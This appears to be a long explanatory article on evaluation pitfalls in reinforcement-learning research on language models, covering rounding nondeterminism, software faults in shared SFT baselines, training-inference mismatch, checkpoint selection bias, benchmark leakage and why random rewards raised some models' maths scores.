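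The variation comes from rounding. These models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order depends on the hardware and the batch size. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that change can alter which one the model chooses. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Once the runs chose different words, the rest of the reasoning could diverge. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation on AIME fell to zero, but memory use and running time doubled.

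Averaging many random samples also reduced the effect. Across six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, the standard deviation of the same model's average score was 1.7 points with 16 samples per question and 0.4 with 64. Sampling noise alone would give about 1.6 and 0.8. Changing the hardware therefore seems to act much like changing the evaluation seed, and to give no setup a lasting advantage. This is another reason to doubt that the 8-point gap Hochlehnert and colleagues found between clusters was mostly a fixed effect of the hardware.

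Developers can now remove this source of variation with much less slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work from September 2025 in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation at temperature 0 to changes in batch size. Its modified software gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. In an experiment reported in *LLM-42* (January 2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut a server's output from 931 tokens per second to about 415. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues, in *Detent*, had reduced the extra time per token to between 4% and 17%. The built-in repeatable modes of two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal.

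Xin and colleagues also tested how server load affects results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature 0 with 8 requests at a time, with 64, and with all 1,319 at once. The wording of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because most of the changes cancelled out. Server load therefore has little effect on the overall score of a large test with short answers. Repeatable outputs help others check a result, but they do not make a small benchmark more representative.

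### Longer tasks

Many developers now test models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two sets of tools and at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the gap was no smaller at temperature 0.

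Small differences early in a task can decide the outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The runs then searched different parts of the code, and only the second fixed the fault. Temperature had a large systematic effect on one model, DeepSWE-preview. With one set of tools, it solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

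Individual results can change more than the overall score shows. In *WatchPoint* (September 2026), a coding model attempted 980 tasks twice at temperature 0, and 113 of them (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. On individual projects with far fewer tasks, scores moved by as much as 30 points. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each reasoning model and method 30 times and found that their scores overlapped enough for a single run of each to reverse a ranking.

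Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These numbers account only for sampling noise on the same 500 tasks.

Some papers now report how much scores vary across repeated runs, but not how much they would vary with different questions. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (June 2026), for example, ran every benchmark eight times and reports standard deviations below 5 points on AIME and below 0.5 on most other tests. It describes its results as statistically reliable because the gains are much larger than these figures. That comparison supports a gain on the questions used, but a claim about other questions needs a larger margin.

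## How often does the gain come from a weak baseline or a software fault?

A baseline that is badly tuned or run on faulty software will score low every time the test is repeated. Averaging over more seeds only makes the wrong comparison more precise. Reinforcement learning researchers had met this problem before they began training language models.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that random variation made many published results hard to interpret. They also found that two code libraries could give drastically different results for the same algorithm, according to a summary in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of PPO's well-known improvement over its predecessor, trust region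 policy optimization (TRPO), to additions in PPO's code that the literature had treated as minor details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that PPO did equally well with its clipping switched off, and that TRPO matched PPO once it had the same additions. The PPO program did outperform the TRPO program, but not because of the clipping formula.

### Two faults in a shared baseline

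The usual way to train a reasoning model is SFT on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model, followed by reinforcement learning. Since 2025, several groups have proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine the two stages. For example, LUFFY adds an expert's solution to each group of answers in GRPO, and HPT switches to SFT on a question when all of the model's attempts fail. These methods address a weakness of GRPO, since a question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to the update. Their developers reported higher scores than SFT followed by reinforcement learning achieved.

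Seven of these papers build on the same SFT setup. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two faults in the software behind that setup.

The more damaging fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A GPU often can't hold a whole batch of long examples, so the software splits the batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser in the computer's main memory. In that mode it copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to main memory, without crashing or printing a warning. If a batch had four micro-batches, three quarters of its examples had no effect on the update.

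The fault dates from September 2024, when a programmer changed the code to fix an earlier problem with adding up gradients (DeepSpeed, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*). Limozin reports in *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* that someone pointed out the new fault in a comment on that change. DeepSpeed accepted this repair in 2026.

The other fault was in OpenRLHF, a post-training framework that uses DeepSpeed. It averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* illustrates the problem with two micro-batches of 10 and 6 tokens. If $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, the correct and faulty averages are

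$$L_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=1}^{16}\ell_t,\qquad L_{\text{faulty}}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\ell_t+\frac16\sum_{t=11}^{16}\ell_t\right)$$

Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a loss of 1 each, and another has 6 tokens with a loss of 2 each. The correct average is 22/16, or 1.375, but the faulty code averages the two micro-batch means and gets 1.5. Each token in the shorter micro-batch has a weight of 1/12, against 1/20 in the longer one, so it counts 1.67 times as much. The update then depends on how the software divides the batch. The same code does no harm in pretraining, where developers pack every micro-batch with an equal number of tokens.

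Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults separately and together, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. They also trained it in verl, a framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The scores are in percent, and the last column includes the standard deviation between training runs.

| SFT software | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 25.8 | 85.9 | 43.8 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
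| Averaging repaired | 28.7 | 85.5 | 44.0 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Gradient copying repaired | 35.1 | 88.6 | 49.4 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 34.9 | 89.7 | 49.8 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 33.6 | 90.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The gradient fault clearly explains most of the 5.7 points. The averaging fault accounts for less than a point, which is barely distinguishable from chance with three runs. The repaired version closely matches verl, which is good evidence that it has no other large fault.

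The gradient fault affected only one side of the published comparisons. LUFFY's SFT baseline ran in OpenRLHF, while its new method ran in verl. If both had run on DeepSpeed with the same settings, the fault might have lowered both scores and distorted the comparison less. The averaging fault was less one-sided, because early versions of verl had it too.

### The comparison after the repairs

With a sound SFT stage, the ordinary sequence scored higher in mathematics than all five mixed-policy methods that Limozin and colleagues compared it with. The maths column below averages six benchmarks, with Minerva replacing MMLU-Pro, so its SFT score differs slightly from the one above. The last column averages three tests of science and general knowledge, which are unlike the training data.

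| Method | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, run again | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, run again | 48.8 | 56.2 |

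Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published result on maths, so two laboratories running the same method can get scores that differ by as much as the 500-step run's lead over SRFT, which is also 3.8 points. However, both reruns scored below the published maths results. If SRFT's score would also drop in a rerun, using its published score makes the lead look too small.

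SRFT stayed 2.6 points ahead of the repaired baseline on the other subjects. Most of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, a science test on which SRFT scored 46.4% and the baseline 40.6%. The lead may be partly luck, because the test has 198 questions and a single score near 46% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. SFT alone scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, about what guessing among four options would give, and most of the recovery came with reinforcement learning.

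The headline result is also harder to interpret because the methods used different amounts of compute. Limozin and colleagues estimate that the sequence with 50 reinforcement learning steps took $3.6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.8\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. Their formula gives about $14\times10^{19}$ for the 500-step version, roughly twice LUFFY's total. The 50-step version is therefore the better basis for claiming that the sequence uses equal or less compute, and it still beat SRFT on maths by 2.4 points.

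The gap was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7% on five maths benchmarks, 22.2 points above HPT, the best competing method. Llama had seen less mathematics in pretraining than Qwen and could initially solve few of the training problems, so reinforcement learning had few correct answers to reward. After SFT, the model earned about 60% of the available reward from the first step of reinforcement learning, while LUFFY and ReLIFT did not come close to that level in 500 steps.

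Part of this gap may come from the number of worked solutions each method used. The SFT stage trained on about 46,000 solutions three times, 138,000 in all. Based on the compute estimate for Qwen, LUFFY used 64,000 and ReLIFT fewer than 9,000. Limozin and colleagues accept that the mixed methods might catch up with longer training. The published scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT on Llama also come from a simpler prompt, which earlier researchers had chosen because they thought Llama couldn't follow the full one. After the repaired SFT, Llama followed the full prompt without trouble.

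These results refute the published claims of superiority on mathematics for these two models. Mixing may still help, since none of these papers tried a mixed-policy stage after a properly trained SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm the full SFT settings behind ReLIFT and HPT, so they assume the faults affected those baselines.

DeepSpeed has had other faults of this kind. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* repairs one that made the library keep only the last of several gradients. Another left part of the gradient out of the average across GPUs. With 8 GPUs and 4 micro-batches, the resulting error was 22% of the gradient, and results changed with the number of examples per GPU even when the total batch size stayed the same. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* warns that silent mistakes in code are harder to find than errors in the mathematics.

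### Unequal tuning

Poor training settings can also weaken a baseline. For its SFT baseline, *SRFT* used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate in the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers, and twice their batch size. Limozin and colleagues trained the baseline both ways, and it averaged 48.3% with SRFT's settings and 53.8% with the other papers' settings. SRFT itself averaged 55.9% on the same tests, so its lead over SFT shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1 when the baseline has the better settings. The poor settings lowered the baseline's score by about as much as the two software faults did.

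The SRFT abstract reports a 9.0% gain over "zero-RL" methods, which start reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Those methods don't train on the worked solutions that SRFT uses, so the gain can't show whether combining supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage is better than running them in sequence.

Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, leave a similar question open. Their method, FEST, needs only 128 worked solutions. They reran most of the rival methods themselves, which is better than copying scores. They left out SFT on its own because it was not competitive, which is unsurprising with 128 examples. But their baselines also don't include SFT on those examples followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, the sequence that did so well in Limozin and colleagues'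 experiments.

The training data can also make an SFT baseline weak. Next-chunk reasoning, a recent proposal, uses reinforcement learning to train a model on textbooks and worked solutions, rewarding reasoning that helps it predict the next passage. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* reports that SFT on a mixture of reasoning data was more accurate and more efficient. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) challenges the broader belief that reinforcement learning carries over to new problems better than SFT. SFT could do better than reinforcement learning on new problems when it had a carefully mixed dataset and the same budget of generated responses.

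But a higher SFT score doesn't guarantee a better model after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* describes models that looked better after SFT but ended up worse after reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore have to run both stages to compare a mixed method with the two-stage sequence. Limozin and colleagues' repaired SFT model, however, started reinforcement learning with a higher reward than the faulty one and finished with a higher score.

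### Starting scores in seven popular papers

Many papers report only how much a model improved from its own starting point, without comparing the method to a rival. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular papers of this kind, including papers on training with random rewards, with a single example, and with the model's own confidence as the reward. They compared these scores with Qwen's official scores and the standardised results of Hochlehnert and colleagues for the same untrained models.

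The papers' starting scores were often much lower. *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on random rewards, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 49% on MATH-500 before training, while the standardised score was 64.3%. If the scores after training are right, the higher starting point removes much of each gain:

| Reward used in training | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.1 |
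| Correct format only | 16.4 | 1.1 |

In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model's standard score. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the papers' evaluation settings were the cause. If so, training may mainly have taught the models to cope with the test's format. Some of Qwen's official scores came from prompts that included solved examples, which the papers did not use. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison not entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few examples in the prompt do.

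When the three posted the analysis on a forum, a commenter objected that they had not tested the trained models under the standard settings. Those settings might add 15 points to every score, before and after training, and leave the gains unchanged. The three replied that a retest would be ideal but, to their knowledge, the developers had not released the trained models. The commenter concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, but did not say the gains were false.

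The settings used in *Spurious Rewards* are unlikely to have lowered every score by 15 points. The paper's model trained on correct answers scored about 78%, so adding 15 points would put it at about 93% under standard settings, far above the 76.5% to 79.4% that comparable models scored in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest. The paper's settings more likely lowered the starting score much more than the final one, though only a test of the trained models could confirm this.

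Neither set of seven papers can show how common the problem is across the field. Chandak and colleagues chose the first set because the papers were popular, and the mixed-policy papers all built on one setup. But both cases show that a weak baseline can affect several well-known papers at once.

### When generation and training disagree

Another software problem affects both the new method and the baseline, but not always equally. Reinforcement learning systems usually generate responses with one program built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute the updates with another, such as FSDP. Both programs load the same parameters, but their rounding errors differ, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. However, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found some tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

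The update formulas assume that the responses came from the policy in training, but they really came from the generator's version of it. Importance sampling can correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the generator gives it 0.4, the token appears too rarely in the responses, and its weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 corrects for this. Many systems calculate both the numerator and denominator of PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ with the training program, so the ratio starts at 1 however much the two programs' probabilities differ, and it doesn't correct for the difference.

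Exact weights can be very large when the programs assign very different probabilities to the same token, and a few of these tokens then dominate the update. Yao and colleagues therefore capped the weight at a constant, a correction called truncated importance sampling (TIS). Several widely used frameworks adopted it within weeks.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the cleanest evidence that the mismatch matters. The paper introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, and compares it with vLLM in training Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both runs used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm without clipping, and differed only in the generator. The reward on AIME 2024 rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.067 with vLLM, but reached 0.534 with VeXact.

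GRPO runs with a smaller model followed the same pattern for each of three seeds. For one seed, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 with vLLM but stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. The usual KL statistics stayed close to those of the healthy run even as the reward fell, so they gave no early warning. A developer who saw only the vLLM run might have blamed GRPO for the drop.

### Algorithms that compensate for the fault

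If the mismatch between the training and inference programs ruins the baseline, an algorithm can beat that baseline by tolerating the mismatch. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed how much of an algorithm's advantage can come from this tolerance. FP16 has 16 bits, like the usual BF16 format, but uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. The next number after 1 that each format can represent is about 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16, so the two programs' rounding errors are much smaller in FP16.

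Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to raise the model's accuracy on these training problems to nearly 100%. They ran the algorithms in two frameworks, verl and Oat, to rule out effects specific to one codebase, and had to fix a fault in verl's version of Dr. GRPO before using it.

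In BF16, the algorithms' results differed widely. Dr. GRPO, the plain baseline, peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat and then collapsed. Adding TIS raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but didn't prevent the collapse. GSPO stayed stable for longer. A stricter correction, which discards whole responses when the programs' results for them differ too much, stayed stable and reached 95%, though it learned slowly. Switching from verl to Oat raised the baseline's peak by 11 points, more than TIS added in either framework.

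In FP16, the differences between the algorithms became "almost indistinguishable". A basic policy gradient with only importance weights reached 99% and beat every corrected method run in BF16. An experimenter working only in BF16 could have reported a real, repeatable gain for GSPO over GRPO that would have mostly disappeared in FP16.

The gain is still useful to a developer who has to train in BF16. FP16 has a narrower range, and Qi and colleagues warn that very large models may exceed it. They found that FP16 helped a 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. But the finding that the algorithms perform almost equally comes from the small set of selected problems and may not hold on harder ones.

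Researchers still disagree about the best remedy. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that importance-sampling corrections sometimes only postponed the collapse, and proposed a learning-rate schedule instead. In the VeXact experiments, however, truncated importance sampling combined with discarding the worst responses came close to the run without any mismatch. If a lower learning rate can prevent the collapse, any new algorithm that happens to make smaller updates may look more stable for that reason alone. Running the baseline with a lower learning rate would be a simple check.

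Mixture-of-experts models are harder to correct, because a small rounding difference can make the two programs choose different parts of the network. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that this makes large disagreements more common. They also noticed that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally. If $p_t$ is the training program's probability for a token and $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ is the factor by which its odds exceed the generator's, the weight is

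$$k_t=p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

When the programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of two, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 1.9, and one with a probability of 0.99 gets only 1.01. A fixed cap of 1.5 would reduce the first weight and leave the second unchanged, although the odds differ by the same factor for both tokens. Calibrated importance sampling limits the difference in odds instead, which gives a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$ for a chosen constant $\lambda$. It had the highest average score on five maths benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

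The result depends on a detail missing from the derivation. For very confident tokens, the cap is so close to 1 that rounding in the stored probabilities affects it, so the researchers kept $1-p_t$ at or above 0.005 when calculating the cap. Without that floor, the average score dropped from 34.8% to 29.0%. Someone who implemented the method from its derivation alone could easily conclude that it had failed to replicate.

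## Can leaked test questions make any reward look effective?

Even with a well-tuned baseline and sound software, a comparison is misleading if the models were already trained on the test questions. Leaked questions are one reason why random rewards have raised some models' scores by more than 20 points, but probably not the only one, because random rewards have also raised scores on questions with no sign of having leaked. On many other models, random rewards have no effect or make the model worse.

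Leakage can happen at three stages. Pretraining data comes largely from the web, where popular benchmarks appear with their solutions. Reinforcement learning data can also include test questions or close copies. One method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), deliberately trains on the test questions and uses the model's most common answer in place of the answer key. Finally, developers can use test scores to choose which checkpoint or settings to report, which biases the reported score upwards even if the model never trains on a test question.

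### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints that are all equally good, each with a true score of 30% on AIME. A developer tests each one once and reports the best. If the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ have a true mean $\mu$ and independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the highest is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s_1,\dots,s_n)\big]=\mu+c_n\,\sigma$$

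where $c_n$ is about 1.16 for 5 scores, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs of one model on AIME 2024. With that much noise, the best of 20 scores is on average $1.87\times4.8\approx9$ points too high, so the developer would report about 39%.

The bias partly cancels if the developer also picks the baseline's best checkpoint by test score. But if the developer chooses from 20 checkpoints for the new method and 5 for the baseline, the new method gains 3.4 points from the extra choices alone. The same calculation applies to learning rates, prompts or anything else the developer selects by test score.

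Averaging ten runs per checkpoint reduces the noise to 1.5 points and the bias to about 2.8. Retesting the chosen checkpoint with new evaluation seeds removes the part of the bias caused by sampling noise, but removing the part caused by the choice of questions requires a separate set of questions.

Selection of this kind occurs even in papers about evaluation. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on maths problems of different difficulty. In one experiment, they chose each model's best checkpoint by accuracy on a balanced test set, then compared the models on the same set.

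### Random rewards on MATH-500

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the best-known case of a worthless reward that appeared to work in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a set of maths problems and changed only the reward rule. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
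| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gives | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a 50% chance for every response) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

These figures differ slightly from those in Chandak and colleagues' analysis, which had 28.8 points for correct answers. The result for wrong answers is somewhat uncertain because Zhu and Kang found many correct labels in wrong-label data of this kind. The random reward does not have this problem because it contained no information about the answers.

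The same random and wrong-answer rewards mostly had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's instruction-tuned maths model gained very little, which fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that the base model's reported starting score was unusually low.

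A test without any training supports this. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanies the paper, reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with the Latin filler text designers use to fill a page raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points. The untrained model reached about 69% with this meaningless prompt, against 71% after training on random rewards. The researchers searched for a prompt that scored well, but on 500 questions that selection can explain only a small part of the 19-point gain.

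The untrained model was therefore already capable of most of the apparent gain from random rewards. This does not explain why a random reward moved the model towards better answers, or why it did so for Qwen in particular.

### Recalled questions and answers

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. To check, they gave each model the first 60% of a question and had it continue by always choosing the most probable token. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers $n>1$ is" and goes on to ask when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only the first 40% of this question, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

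The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing 40% of a question exactly, in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen2.5 models, it got only 2.0% right. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data, because the LiveMathBench result shows that a model can rarely guess the rest of a question it hasn't seen.

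The fact that the questions leaked doesn't prove that the leak caused the gains from random rewards. For that, Wu and colleagues needed questions that Qwen could not have seen, so they wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300, first with 5 calculation steps per problem and then with 10. The answers are often long decimals, which a model almost never gets exactly right, so they gave partial credit:

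$$r=1-\tfrac12\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big)-\tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct answer and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 receives a reward of about 0.75, and an answer of 101 receives just under 0.5.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought small gains at most on the 5-step problems, and these gains largely disappeared on the 10-step problems. With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, performance collapsed.

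Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500, and that their experiment with long decimal sums rules out Qwen's mathematical ability as the cause. That experiment can't rule out ability, because it differs from the MATH-500 one in more than leakage. Its reward gave partial credit, and it used sums instead of word problems. A habit that helps with one kind of problem may not help with the other.

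Scores on newer competition problems also suggest leakage, but this evidence has similar limits. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, written after the model's training data ended, all the rewards except the one for correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could harder questions, and each test has only 30 questions.

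Shao and colleagues also report evidence against pure recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not have done by repeating stored answers. It may have memorised the solution method along with the question. That would still be leakage, but it is much closer to what people mean by knowing how to do mathematics.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. The choice of questions weakens this evidence, because the paper treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned something new would show the same change.

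### How random rewards can change a model

Shao and colleagues traced an effect of random rewards in GRPO to clipping, which stops a token's probability from moving too far on one batch. A random reward is as likely to give a token a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes should cancel on average.

In terms of the PPO ratio $\rho$, the average push on a token, for some positive size $\mu$, is

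$$G(\rho)=\begin{cases}+\mu & \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu & \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

The upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel while it stays between the limits. If it falls below the lower limit, clipping blocks further downward pushes but not upward ones, so the probability rises again. Above the upper limit, clipping blocks only the upward pushes, so the probability falls.

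Clipping is symmetrical for a token that started at 50%, whose limits are 40% and 60% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. But a token that started at 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. It can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can push it back up but never down. The same is true of every token that started above about 83%. Over many updates, the policy becomes even more likely to produce tokens that were already very likely.

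Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested for this bias in the two-armed bandit, one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning. The policy chooses repeatedly between two options with the same average reward, so the rewards favour neither. REINFORCE, which has no clipping, showed no consistent drift, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option the policy was more likely to choose at the start. The problem involves no language or test questions, so GRPO's bias doesn't depend on leakage.

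They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with random rewards. Performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, an algorithm that fits changes in the policy's probabilities to differences in reward. Both algorithms improved the model when the rewards were correct. Random rewards changed performance considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one training seed but made it worse with another.

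The 21.4-point gain is unlikely to be luck. Shao and colleagues varied the chance of a reward from 0.1% to 70%, and all four settings eventually gained 15 to 20 points. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, as their explanation predicts. However, the runs without clipping varied widely between seeds, and some improved by chance. Clipping therefore explains why random rewards tend to help, but it doesn't determine the result of any single run.

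The bias can raise a score only if the model's existing habits are good. Shao and colleagues found such a habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can't run code but writes Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses and makes up the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

Other experiments suggest that writing code does help this model. Making it start every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4, so writing more code doesn't help every model.

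Code can't be the whole explanation even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response that mentioned Python, rewarding the model for putting an answer in a box no longer raised the MATH-500 score, but rewarding wrong answers raised it as much as before. Less repetition may also have helped. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they give clipping bias as the explanation and treat code as one example of a habit that it can amplify.

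### Gains without leaked questions

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports a case in which random rewards raised scores on clean questions, which is evidence that such gains do not require leakage. (This team is different from the one behind RandomCalculation.) The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO on maths problems and, in separate runs, on logic puzzles. The tests included KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge. The table gives scores in percent.

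| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the Operation puzzles by 26.4 points, more than on MATH-500. They also raised Llama's score on these puzzles, although they lowered its maths score. Yet neither model could complete a single Operation question exactly, even when given the first 80% of the question.

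The researchers attribute this to model–task alignment, their term for a model already being good at the task. They measure it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model with a high pass@k can often find the right answer, but not reliably, so almost any training that makes it more consistent may raise its score. If pass@k is low, the model has to learn something new, which requires correct rewards.

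This explanation fits most but not all of the results. The researchers classed SynLogic, another set of puzzles, as a poor match for Qwen, yet random rewards raised its score there from 1.5% to 10.2%. Part of the gain on the Operation puzzles may also come from formatting, because rewarding only the answer's format added 10.0 points. A model could also have seen a reworded question, or only its answer, and still be unable to complete the original text. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the claim that random rewards need leaked questions to work.

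Most of the explanations are compatible because they concern different steps. Clipping explains why a random reward changes the model and why the change favours responses that were already likely. Whether the score then rises depends on those responses, which may be memorised answers, a useful method such as writing code, or answers in the required format. All of these can raise pass@k, so leakage is one of several reasons a model may suit a test.

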